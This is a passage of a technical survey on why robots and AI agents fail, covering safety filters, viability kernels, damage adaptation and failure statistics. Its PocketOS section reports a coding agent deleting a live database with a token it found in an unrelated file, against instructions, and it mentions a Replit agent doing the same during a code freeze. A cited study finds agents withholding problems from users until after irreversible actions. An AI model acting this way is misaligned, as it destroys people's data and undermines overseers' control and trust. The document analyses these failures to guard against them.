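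Agents often act without gathering information available to them. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on each of two benchmarks and found that the agent had acted before obtaining information it needed in 8 failures on one and 11 on the other. Feedback on an action can also be misleading. *WebFovea* (2026) describes a web agent whose feedback program monitored only the main part of each page. When the agent clicked something in an embedded frame, the program reported "no detectable change", and the agent abandoned an action that had worked.

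Many web agents wait a fixed time after each action, then read a page that may still be loading. *WEBSERV* (2025) presents a system that waits until the page has requested no data for a set period, half a second by default. If that never happens, the system returns an explicit error, which an agent is much more likely to notice than a half-empty page.

Looking again also takes time, during which the world may change. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, asked an agent to click a balloon moving across a screen. At two pixels a second, the agent's original click hit the balloon in all 100 trials. When they made the model start again with a newer image, the click missed every time because the balloon had moved before the model finished. At four pixels a second, both methods failed in every trial. But a small program that updated only the click's position just before the agent clicked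 succeeded in all 100 trials at both speeds.

That program works because the right action stays the same and only the balloon's position changes. In another task, the agent had to respond to a trading signal that reversed while the model was thinking. Updating a target's location was no use there because the agent had to make a new decision, and the signal could change again before the agent finished.

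## Missing actuators and situations with no acceptable action

An agent can detect everything relevant and work out what it means in time, but still fail because none of its available actions is acceptable. In the earlier notation, *A* (the available actions) and *Acc(s)* (the acceptable ones) have no member in common. This can happen in four ways.

| Why no action is acceptable | In a robot | In a software agent | What would have helped |
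|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never had the actuator | A CoBot has no arm to press a lift button | A customer-service agent has no tool for refunds | The actuator, or a person who can do the job |
| The actuator broke | A knee motor loses power | The payment service is down | A repair, a spare or another method |
| Somebody forbade its use | A car's software limits how hard it may brake | The agent can read an account but may not change it | Permission, if the ban was a mistake |
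| It is too late | The brakes work, but the obstacle is too close | The email has gone to the wrong person | An earlier action |

The reasons agents fail can combine. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's limit on braking prevented a safe stop only because the software had detected the emergency so late.

### Too late to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to begin braking and then slows down at a rate *a*. Its stopping distance is

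*d = vt + v²/(2a)*.

At 20 metres a second (45 miles an hour), with a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road, the stopping distance is 10 + 28.6 = 38.6 metres. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it is 60 metres. If the car comes round a bend and finds an obstacle 30 metres away, with no room to swerve, it will hit the obstacle on either surface.

The car did have an acceptable action earlier, which was to approach the bend more slowly. Setting *d* equal to the distance it can see, *D*, and solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

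*v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aD)*.

| Road | Braking | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Speed on hitting an obstacle first seen at 30 m | Highest safe speed for a 30 m view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7 m/s² | 38.6 m | 11.0 m/s | 17.3 m/s (39 mph) |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 60 m | 15.5 m/s | 13.6 m/s (30 mph) |
| Icy | 2 m/s² | 110 m | 17.9 m/s | 10.0 m/s (22 mph) |

On the dry road, the car is only 2.7 metres per second too fast, but it hits the obstacle at 11 metres per second. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so a car that starts slightly too fast is still moving quickly when it reaches the obstacle.

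UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, ties a car's permitted speed to how far it can detect other road users. A car with a top speed of 60 km/h must be able to detect them at least 46 metres away, according to Law Insider's *Forward detection range Sample Clauses*, and higher speeds require a longer range. By the formula above, a car needs 43 metres to stop from 60 km/h on the wet road, so 46 is just enough. The regulation's later version permits 130 km/h, according to *ALKS* by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. From that speed, the car in the example would need 111 metres to stop on the dry road and 181 on the wet one.

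A standard that rules out any chance of a collision would leave a driverless car with no acceptable action on most streets, even if it slowed down early. If a child might step out from between parked cars five metres ahead, the highest safe speed on a dry road is 5.6 metres a second, or about 12 miles an hour. Few people drive past every row of parked cars that slowly, and a driverless car that did would hold up traffic. Its designers therefore have to decide how small the chance of such a collision must be for a higher speed to be acceptable.

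### The viability kernel

Viability theory generalises the calculation of a safe speed. Let *K* be the set of states that meet the minimum standard, such as those where the car hasn't hit anything. The viability kernel is the part of *K* from which some sequence of actions keeps the agent in *K* for ever. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, 30 metres from an obstacle, is still in *K* but outside the kernel, because it can no longer avoid a collision.

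*Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) applies the idea beyond vehicles, to harvesting from ecosystems, and credits the term to the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a simple way to compute the kernel. The program lists every combination of state and action that doesn't immediately cause failure. It deletes any combination that leads to a state outside the list, then any state with no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

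Suppose a car moves along a row of squares towards a wall, at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one, and then it moves as many squares as its speed. The table shows what the program does with each state.

| Free squares before the wall | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps | Keeps | Deletes at once | Deletes at once |
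| 1 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Deletes at once |
| 2 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Deletes on the next pass |
| 3 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

With one free square and a speed of 3, the car can slow only to 2, so it hits the wall immediately. With two free squares, it can slow to 2 and end the step just short of the wall, but on the next step it has to move at least one more square. The crash is therefore certain while the car still has two free squares. Another pass deletes no more states, so the kernel consists of the remaining 12.

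Engineers often calculate the kernel using backward reachability analysis. They start with the states that count as failure and work backwards to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. The remaining states form the kernel.

Either calculation takes far more computation as the number of variables grows. If each variable can take 100 values, distance and speed give 10,000 states. A more realistic model of a car has six variables (two position coordinates, direction, speed, steering angle and sideways slide), which give a trillion states. Adding the position, direction and speed of one other car gives 10²⁰. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard method that scores how safe each state is. For systems with simple linear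 behaviour, engineers can instead fit an ellipsoid or a many-sided shape inside the kernel, which leaves out some safe states but includes no unsafe ones.

A coarse grid can make the opposite mistake and label an unsafe speed safe. If a program rounds speeds to the nearest metre per second, it will treat 17.4 as 17 and label it safe when visibility is 30 metres, although the car needs 30.3 metres to stop. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns of such errors and presents a method that errs on the side of caution at any resolution.

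### Safety filters and their assumptions

A safety filter is a program between the agent's policy and its actuators. If a command would keep the agent in the kernel, the filter passes it on. Otherwise it substitutes the closest command that would. In the example with squares, suppose the car has three free squares and a speed of 2, and the policy commands a speed of 3. The car would then be touching the wall at speed 3, which is outside the kernel, so the filter holds its speed at 2. On the next step, only braking keeps the car in the kernel, so the filter will make the car brake whatever the policy commands. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) explains that for many robots, finding the closest such command is simple enough to do while the robot is moving.

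The policy can then be a trained model that nobody fully understands, because the guarantee depends on the filter's model of the world, not on the policy. The car must start inside the kernel, its sensors must measure its speed and the obstacle's distance accurately enough, and its brakes must work as well as the designers assumed. A filter designed for a wet road will allow 13.6 metres a second with a 30-metre view. If the road is icy, the car will hit the obstacle at 9.6 metres a second. The filter must also account correctly for what other road users can do. On a single-track road, the obstacle may be an oncoming car, so each car must be able to stop within half the view. That lowers the safe speed on a dry road from 17.3 to 11.4 metres a second.

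Designers can allow for a range of road surfaces and of behaviour by other road users, so that the kernel contains only states from which the agent can cope with anything in that range. But the wider the range, the smaller the kernel. A car that had to be able to cope with any other car swerving into it at any moment would never join a motorway.

The filter also prevents only what its designers defined as failure. A filter designed only to keep the car from hitting something in front of it would have let Cruise's taxi drive on with a woman underneath.

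### Finding new actions after damage

When an actuator breaks, some actions disappear from *A*, but an acceptable one that the agent has never used may remain. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) showed in *Robots that can adapt like animals* how a damaged robot could find such an action by trial and error. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors. Before any damage, the researchers searched in simulation for the fastest gait of each type. A gait's type was defined by whether each leg touches the ground 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the time. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types, and the search found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

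When the damaged robot slowed down, it tried the most promising gait and measured its speed with a depth camera. It then revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied heavily on the broken leg performed badly, the robot lowered its predictions for others that did the same. It stopped searching once it had tried a gait at least 90% as fast as the highest speed it still predicted for any gait.

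In separate tests, the researchers shortened one leg, cut its power, removed it, and removed two legs. The damage reduced the speed of the robot's standard gait from 0.24 metres a second to 0.05 at most. After the robot adapted, its speed ranged from 0.17 metres a second with two legs missing to 0.24 with one shortened. Adapting took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. The robot didn't have to identify what was broken, so nobody had to foresee each kind of damage. The same method let an arm with eight joints drop a ball into a bin despite 14 different combinations of faults, usually within 30 seconds.

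More recent robots adapt faster. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (*LocoFormer*, 2025) trained one model on about 100,000 randomly generated robots in simulation and gave it a memory that carries over from one attempt to the next. When they locked a knee of a real four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight onto the other legs and was walking after two or three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it began walking by swinging its thighs widely. The training had included neither kind of damage. These are demonstrations, though, without success rates like those Cully and colleagues measured over hundreds of trials.

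Adaptation can't replace an action that no remaining part can perform. A six-legged robot that loses a leg may find a new gait using the others, but a hotel robot that loses one of its two driven wheels can't find another way to move. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026), adaptation shortened a robot arm's recovery from weakened motors by up to 19.5%, but helped less as the faults became severe. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) improved on a method modelled on Cully's in 108 simulated tasks, but the robots still walked badly after losing all or part of a leg.

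### When one failure is final

A six-legged robot that tries a bad gait ends up on the floor, a few centimetres down, and can try again. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a robot on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. A damaged drone doesn't get a third attempt. If each trial has a 5% chance of destroying the machine, the chance of losing it within eight trials is

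*1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%*.

Trial and error is suitable only if even the bad trials leave the agent inside the viability kernel.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try everything, which relies on every mistake being recoverable. If some mistakes aren't, even a small risk in each round adds up. An agent that avoids catastrophe with 99.9% probability in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while doing nearly as well as the mentor.

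Another solution is to train the robot on simulated failures. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a 68-kilogram four-legged robot on simulated losses of motor power. Without any practice falls, the real robot then kept walking on flat ground when a rear knee lost power. This works for faults that designers thought to simulate, but the problem of cases they leave out remains.

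### Software agents without the right tool

A software agent whose tools can't do the job should normally report this. *UniACE* (2026), a set of tests for agents, lists the ways they fail to do so: calling a tool that doesn't exist, using an irrelevant one, giving up without explanation or finding a destructive workaround. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes tasks with required tools removed, and many open-source models attempted them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did badly, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most reliable overall. Both models are now old.

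Test designers disagree about workarounds. *UniACE* gives full marks to an agent that finds a valid one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) marks a workaround as a failure, which is reasonable for its own tasks because their tools cannot reach the goal by any route. Outside a test, the agent has to judge whether another route exists and is safe.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs,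 that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions, so the agent could delete the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds.

The next morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the recent data.

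The agent had at least one acceptable action, since it could have asked about the login. It reasoned badly instead, and an extra actuator turned that mistake into a disaster. With a token that covered only web addresses, the same decision would have produced an error message. Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the token's broad access. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious.

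PocketOS had not knowingly given the agent the power to delete live data. But if an agent can read files and run commands, its *A* includes every action that any password in those files allows. According to Crane, the agent also had instructions not to take destructive steps that nobody had requested. An instruction makes an action less likely but does not remove it from *A*. In an earlier case, reported by Fortune (2025), a Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent all changes.

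A robot with a missing leg should also look for another way to act when its usual one is blocked. The robot could recover from a wrong guess about a gait, but the agent was guessing about a command that could not be undone.

### What an undo is worth

A perfect policy can only gain from an extra actuator, because it can always leave it unused. A real policy will sometimes use it wrongly. Suppose a deletion tool saves an employee two minutes each time, worth $1, but one use in 10,000 destroys data worth $20,000. The mistakes then cost an average of

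*$20,000 ÷ 10,000 = $2*

per use, so the agent is better off without the tool. If an undo cuts the damage from each mistake to $500, the average falls to five cents and the tool is well worth having.

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API erased them immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API, so a mistaken deletion can now be undone if somebody notices it in time.

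Users may not hear about the problem from the agent. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents with tools that returned only part of the relevant information. The agents went ahead more readily when the action was reversible, and 11 of the 12 that did so told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs. They did not always tell the user in time when the action was irreversible, either. In one version of the test, when Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, its final message mentioned a second matching record 63% of the time, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

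Developers can make an agent ask for approval before it does anything it can't reverse, but they first have to know which actions those are. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility, with rules that also depend on what the agent asks the tool to do. In recorded runs, a check based on the ratings intercepted the relevant action in all 29 attacks it could be tested on. A simpler check that only distinguished reading from writing intercepted it in 18. The new check added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs.

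Waghmare and Sufi also found that recovery depends on what the agent saved beforehand and what has changed since. If a colleague has spent a day editing a file after the agent altered it, restoring the old copy will erase that work.

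## What failure records show about the share of each cause

Sentry is a robot submarine that surveys the deep seabed, usually for 12 to 24 hours at a time. After each dive, its operators write a short account of what it was supposed to do and what it did. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed these accounts for 445 dives, which lasted about 5,400 hours in total. Nothing went wrong on 253 dives. Another 168 departed from the plan but still completed the mission, and 24 were aborted.

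The researchers sorted the causes into hardware, software, the environment and human error. Hardware was the most common cause, which they link to the mechanical stress of deep dives, but no cause accounted for a majority. They don't give a percentage for each one.

The language models GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the sorting. They read each account and answered a list of questions, one of which required them to name a single cause. The models agreed on 264 of 387 categorisations (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. Disagreements about whether a dive had failed arose because GPT-4o counted any fault as a failure, while Claude counted the dive as a success if Sentry had completed its mission anyway. Thierauf and Scheutz used GPT-4o's stricter reading because they define a failure as any departure from the plan.

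That definition greatly affects the numbers. Sentry had one dive that departed from the plan for every 28 hours of operation, but only one abort for every 225 hours. The wider count also includes events that have little to do with the robot, such as the operators running out of time.

A single label can also leave out other possible causes of a failure. On one dive, a methane sensor mounted on the outside of Sentry caused so much uneven drag that the vehicle drifted off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres a second. This could count as a hardware problem, a human error by whoever mounted the sensor, or a weakness in the steering software. The label "environment" is even less specific. If a current pushes Sentry off course, its thrusters may be too weak, it may have no way to measure the current, or its program may not allow for currents.

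### Earlier counts of robot failures

In the early 2000s, Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy collected failure data on ground robots used for military work and for search and rescue. Their 2005 paper, *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, combined ten studies covering 15 models. The robots averaged only 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one study, half the failures came from effectors, the parts that move the robot or handle objects. In another, 54% came from the control system.

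The ranking also changed within one group's data. An analysis of 13 robots over two years put the mechanical platform first for field robots, with 42% of failures against 29% for the control system. The later *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) covered 15 robots over three years and put the control system first, with 32%, and the platform second. Carlson and colleagues warn that the times between failures varied too widely for their averages to predict future ones. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, adds that the average time between failures, 6 to 20 hours, depends partly on what counts as a failure.

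Wienke and Wrede (2017) surveyed developers for *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* and received 61 complete answers, mostly from university researchers. Respondents rated hardware as the most frequent cause of failure, followed by problems such as wrong configuration and poor coordination between programs. This contradicted an earlier study of robot faults. But when Wienke and Wrede asked for a typical bug, 10 of the 21 answers described basic programming errors such as memory leaks. They suspect that developers notice these errors at once and think of them as part of the job, so they don't remember them as failures.

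The survey did not list the environment as a possible cause, because it isn't a defect in any part of the robot, but eight people wrote it in. A list of defects leaves out what ISO calls an insufficiency.

These results are mainly of historical interest. The robots in Carlson and Murphy's studies are more than 20 years old, and people drove many of them by remote control.

### Disengagement reports for driverless cars

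From 2014, California required companies testing driverless cars to report and explain every "disengagement", when the driving system switched off because of a failure or a test driver took over for safety. This produced thousands of reports a year, but the explanations are often of little use.

Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 6,584 reports from 2023 and found only 312 different descriptions, because each company reused its own standard wording. One description gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue". Ward used a program to sort the descriptions into eight groups and named each group based on its most common words. The largest group contains 1,926 reports, 29% of the total, of wrong predictions that led to a poor choice of path. A company that used one template very often could have a large effect on that percentage.

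*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) quotes an older analysis by Boggs and colleagues, which attributed 35% of disengagements to planning, 26% to hardware and software, 21% to perception and 7% to control. The two sets of figures shouldn't be read as a trend, because the same error, such as wrongly predicting that a cyclist will stop, might be classed as planning in one scheme and perception in another.

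Many disengagements were also precautions. Ward cites a study of reports up to 2020 in which test drivers had started 80% of the disengagements. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that only about one in five of the manual takeovers they reported would otherwise have ended in a collision. Some drivers take over sooner than others, so a company can report more disengagements because its drivers are more careful.

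California's disengagement reports left out a great deal of driving. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) says that companies did not have to report disengagements on private roads, in other states, in simulation or in commercial service. The department adds that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Waymo, whose commercial trips were exempt, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

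California abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking during tests, and "immobilisations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Until then, the department knew about stranded cars only from the news and social media. The new data should make it easier to measure how often cars get stuck, but perhaps not to find out why. For each immobilisation, the Assembly's paper lists details such as how long the car was stationary and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but not what made it stop. The rules also define a system failure as a malfunction, so companies may not have to report cases where a test driver takes over from a car that has no fault but is about to make a bad decision.

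### Robots that stop looking too soon

Recent tests of AI agents show the share of each cause much more clearly, because researchers can record everything the agent received and did. In *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), AI models controlled a simulated kitchen robot with one arm and three cameras. In each of the ten tasks, the robot had to find hidden information, such as which drawer contained an object or what label was on the bottom of a mug. The two best models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in about 24% and 23% of attempts.

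The researchers then analysed the failures of three of the models.

| Cause of failure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| Wrong decision | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Failed movement | 23% | 21% | 19% |
| Unrepaired side effect | 13% | 7% | 12% |

"Missing evidence" here means that the agent never looked. It might leave a drawer closed, or sort a cube without checking every side. The cameras were working, and the unopened drawer or box had typically been in view at least five times. Most of these failures count as reasoning failures under the ordered test for causes, because the agent could have obtained the information. A wrong decision means that the agent ignored evidence in the camera images or acted against it. Side effects include spilling a mug's contents on the floor when tipping the mug to read its label.

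Some agents used all 200 decisions allowed per attempt, and 19% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures were in attempts that reached this limit. About half of these failures involved hiding places it had never opened. It might have reached some of them with more decisions.

Two further tests support the finding that looking was a bigger problem than moving. When the researchers supplied the hidden information and tested individual skills, such as opening a drawer, the three models succeeded 72% to 81% of the time. In the second test, on four of the tasks, covering an object at the start raised the number of goals missed for lack of evidence from 0.62 to 0.94 per attempt, while the number missed through wrong decisions stayed at about 1.3. The second test is better evidence than the labels alone because the researchers changed one condition and measured which failures increased.

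The exact ranking is less certain because it depends on how failures are counted. Liu and colleagues gave every failed attempt equal weight and divided that weight among the goals the agent missed. If every missed goal counts equally instead, Opus 5.5 has 470 wrong decisions and 395 cases of missing evidence, so wrong decisions overtake missing evidence as its main cause of failure. One task, in which the robot stamps a pattern onto a board, accounts for 193 of those wrong decisions, because a single failed attempt can leave several stamps wrong.

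The table also has no rows for broken motors or missing arms. Nothing wears out in the simulation, and the researchers designed the tasks for the robot's own arm and cameras. The results are evidence of how these models explore, but not of how often a real kitchen robot would fail for lack of hardware.

### Failures in software agents' logs

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined 170 failed runs by software agents. They labelled each run by its "critical failure", the first failure the agent did not recover from. The columns below cover a shop assistant, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services, a team of agents doing web and file tasks, and a mixture of runs from two earlier collections.

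| Critical failure | Shop | Cloud faults | Web and files | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | 21% | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Did not follow instructions or the plan | 21% | 24% | 18% | 33% |
| Lacked information about the request | 33% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Misunderstood the goal | 15% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Invented information | 3% | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| Met a safety rule or a website's access block | 0% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
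| Had no tool for the request | 5% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Could not reach an outside service | 3% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| Made an invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The columns differ largely because the agents' tasks differ. Shoppers leave out details the agent needs, and websites block automated visitors. Each column covers only 39 to 45 runs, so one run changes a figure by more than two percentage points. The shop assistant used GPT-4o, now an old model.

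The share of each cause also depends on how researchers collect failures. Only one of the 170 runs failed critically because of an invalid tool call, whereas Shah and colleagues, who drew their catalogue from code repairs, found that mismatched data formats were the most common root cause.

Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 runs on web and file tasks, nearly seven per run, and most runs contained several. In one run, the labellers of an earlier dataset put the decisive mistake at step 3, where a browsing agent could not open some documents. But the system recovered by passing the job to an agent that reads files. Barke and colleagues put the critical failure at step 33, where that second agent tried to open a file that did not exist. The run therefore counts as an access problem in the earlier dataset and as invented information in theirs.

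Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, use a third rule and choose the error whose consequences best explain the bad result. They argue that labelling the first possible mistake gives too much weight to minor errors, since capable agents often correct these themselves. Their rule is sensible but requires more judgment, and two people could easily disagree about which error best explains the result.

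Instructions to labellers can also bias the results towards one cause. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), GPT-4o sorted the failures and was told to record a gap in specialist knowledge if an expert would have avoided the mistake. An expert would avoid most mistakes, including careless ones, so this rule probably makes missing knowledge look more common than it is.

Labels from language models are not very reliable. Barke and colleagues' human labellers agreed closely with one another, but even the best versions of their automatic system chose the same category as the humans in only 46% to 66% of runs, depending on the type of work. Newer models may do better, but until someone checks their labels against careful human ones, a difference of a few percentage points between two causes is very weak evidence that one is more common than the other.

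### How the counting rule changes the ranking

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a sign. The Assembly's paper explains that a diagnostic program had probably mistaken a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. An investigator could blame the bug in the diagnostic program or the lack of a safe way to stop after a shutdown. The Tempe and Cruise crashes also each had several causes.

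An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a hotel robot fails ten times, and for each failure an investigator works out what went wrong, in order.

| Failures | First error | Next error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The scanner misses a mirrored door (sensing) | The robot does not consider that the door may have moved (reasoning) |
| 3 | A bug deletes a message from the lift | The robot does not ask for it again (reasoning) |
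| 2 | The robot misjudges the space in the lift (reasoning) | None |
| 1 | The scanner misses a glass panel (sensing) | A bug switches off the bumper |

The investigator can count only the first error in each failure, count every cause that contributed, or divide each failure equally among its causes.

| Cause | First error only | Any contributing cause | Divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
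| Bugs | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 10 |

Reasoning ranks last by the first method and first by the other two, although nobody disputes what happened. The middle column is the most useful for deciding what to repair. If each failure needed all its causes, better reasoning would have prevented nine of the ten failures, and a better scanner would have prevented five. The column adds up to 18 because it counts a failure once for each repair that would have prevented it, so its figures are not shares of a whole.

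Suppose the company fits a scanner that detects mirrors and glass perfectly, leaving only five failures. Bugs are the first error in the same three failures as before, but their share has doubled from 30% to 60%. Counting failures per 1,000 hours for each cause avoids this confusion, since the rate for bugs would not have changed.

No method of counting can include failures that nobody noticed. If *Nᵢ* is the true number of failures with cause *i*, and *dᵢ* is the fraction that somebody notices and records, the recorded share is

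*Nᵢdᵢ ÷ (N₁d₁ + N₂d₂ + …)*.

Suppose a fleet has 50 jammed wheels and 50 bad decisions. Staff notice 90% of the jammed wheels, because the robots stop moving, but only 30% of the bad decisions. The record then contains 45 jammed wheels and 15 bad decisions, so hardware appears to cause 75% of failures instead of 50%. The same bias probably affects accounts written by operators, such as Sentry's.

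The records are weakest on rare cases and costly hardware, two of the four causes that engineers usually name. Their categories mostly describe what went wrong, not why the agent couldn't handle the situation. The closest mention of costly hardware in any of them is from one respondent to Wienke and Wrede's survey, who cited hardware limitations. Staff also have no reason to report a failure when a hotel robot waits for somebody to press the lift button, however often this happens, because the robot is doing what its maker intended.

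## Noticing an unforeseen situation and choosing a fallback

Designers can't anticipate every situation an agent will meet, but they can prepare it to recognise the ones they didn't anticipate. If smoke drifts into a corridor where a hotel robot is working, for example, the robot needs to notice that its normal policy doesn't apply and then choose a fallback, such as stopping, retreating or asking a person. Rare cases, costly hardware, software bugs and missing abilities can each make either step fail.

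| Source of failure | Why the robot may not notice | Why it may notice and still respond badly |
|---|---|---|
| Case left out | Nobody tested its alarm with smoke, which it takes for poor lighting | Its only fallback is to stop, which blocks the escape route |
| Costly hardware | It has one kind of scanner, so no second reading contradicts the first | It has no mobile connection for calling staff when the wifi fails |
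| Bug | The program discards the alarm | The emergency routine, which hardly ever runs, crashes |
| Missing reasoning | It detects smoke but doesn't connect smoke with fire | It can't work out a clear route in time |
| Missing sensor | Its sensors sit near the floor, where the air is still clear | It can't tell whether the place it retreats to is in people's way |
| Missing actuator | It can't tilt its camera up to check | It can't open the door to a side room |

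A missing sensor is the hardest of these to work around, because no alarm program can distinguish smoke from clear air if the robot's sensors give the same readings in both.

### Four kinds of alarm

One approach is to measure how far an observation is from the training data. It isn't enough to check each reading separately. Suppose a robot's motors usually draw more current when it drives faster, with a correlation, *ρ*, of 0.9. If *z₁* and *z₂* are the distances of current and speed from their averages, in standard deviations, the usual measure of how odd the combination is (the Mahalanobis distance, *D*) is given by

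*D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)*.

When the current and the speed are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, *D* is only 1.5. When the current is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the speed is 1.5 below, *D* is 6.7, which may mean the wheels are caught in a carpet.

With camera images, "far" is much harder to define. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models then assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the photographs of animals and vehicles.

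Developers can also train several models from different random starting points and raise an alarm when the models disagree. The models have usually learned to agree on familiar cases, but their answers to unfamiliar ones depend more on chance. Models trained on the same data can still make the same mistake, as separately written programs sometimes do. If the data included no clean glass, for example, all of the models may report open space with high confidence when they encounter it.

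A third alarm compares what happens with what the agent predicted. A robot that drives one metre towards a wall five metres away should measure four metres. If it still measures five, its wheels may be slipping, or the object it took for a wall may be moving. The comparison can reveal a problem that no single observation would, but only if the problem changes something the agent both predicts and measures.

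The simplest method is to time the agent's progress. If a lift trip normally takes two minutes and has never taken more than six, a robot still waiting after ten should try something else. This works whether the cause is a mirrored door, a bug or a fire alarm, so a timer can catch failures that the other three methods miss. But it reacts late, and a pavement robot will have hit the glass long before any timer runs out.

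### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Even a very accurate alarm is usually wrong when emergencies are rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is an emergency, and a detector catches 99% of emergencies but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary situations. A million situations include 100 emergencies, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms, or 101 for each true one. When the alarm goes off, the chance of a real emergency is

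*99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%*.

Requiring a second, equally accurate detector to agree would make true and false alarms about equally common if the two detectors' errors were independent. As with duplicate sensors, the errors often won't be independent, since low sun, for example, might fool both detectors.

Whether 101 false alarms are too many depends on what the agent does about them. If each one costs *c*, and responding to a real emergency prevents harm *H*, it is worth responding to every alarm when

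*H > 101 × c*.

If the robot slows down for a few seconds, at a cost of one cent, the response is worthwhile when the emergency would do more than about a dollar of harm. If it calls an employee, at a cost of $5, the harm would have to exceed $505. Designers can therefore make the alarm sensitive if the robot first responds in a cheap way, such as slowing down and looking again, and calls a person only if the alarm persists.

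### Eight requirements for a response

Wray and colleagues, who introduced the idea of design scope, list eight things an agent's response to an unforeseen situation should achieve:

1. *Survive.* The agent can't learn from repeated attempts if the first may destroy it or do serious damage.
2. *Allow for irreversible changes*, such as spent fuel and lost time.
3. *Cope with long, complicated tasks* whose goals may conflict.
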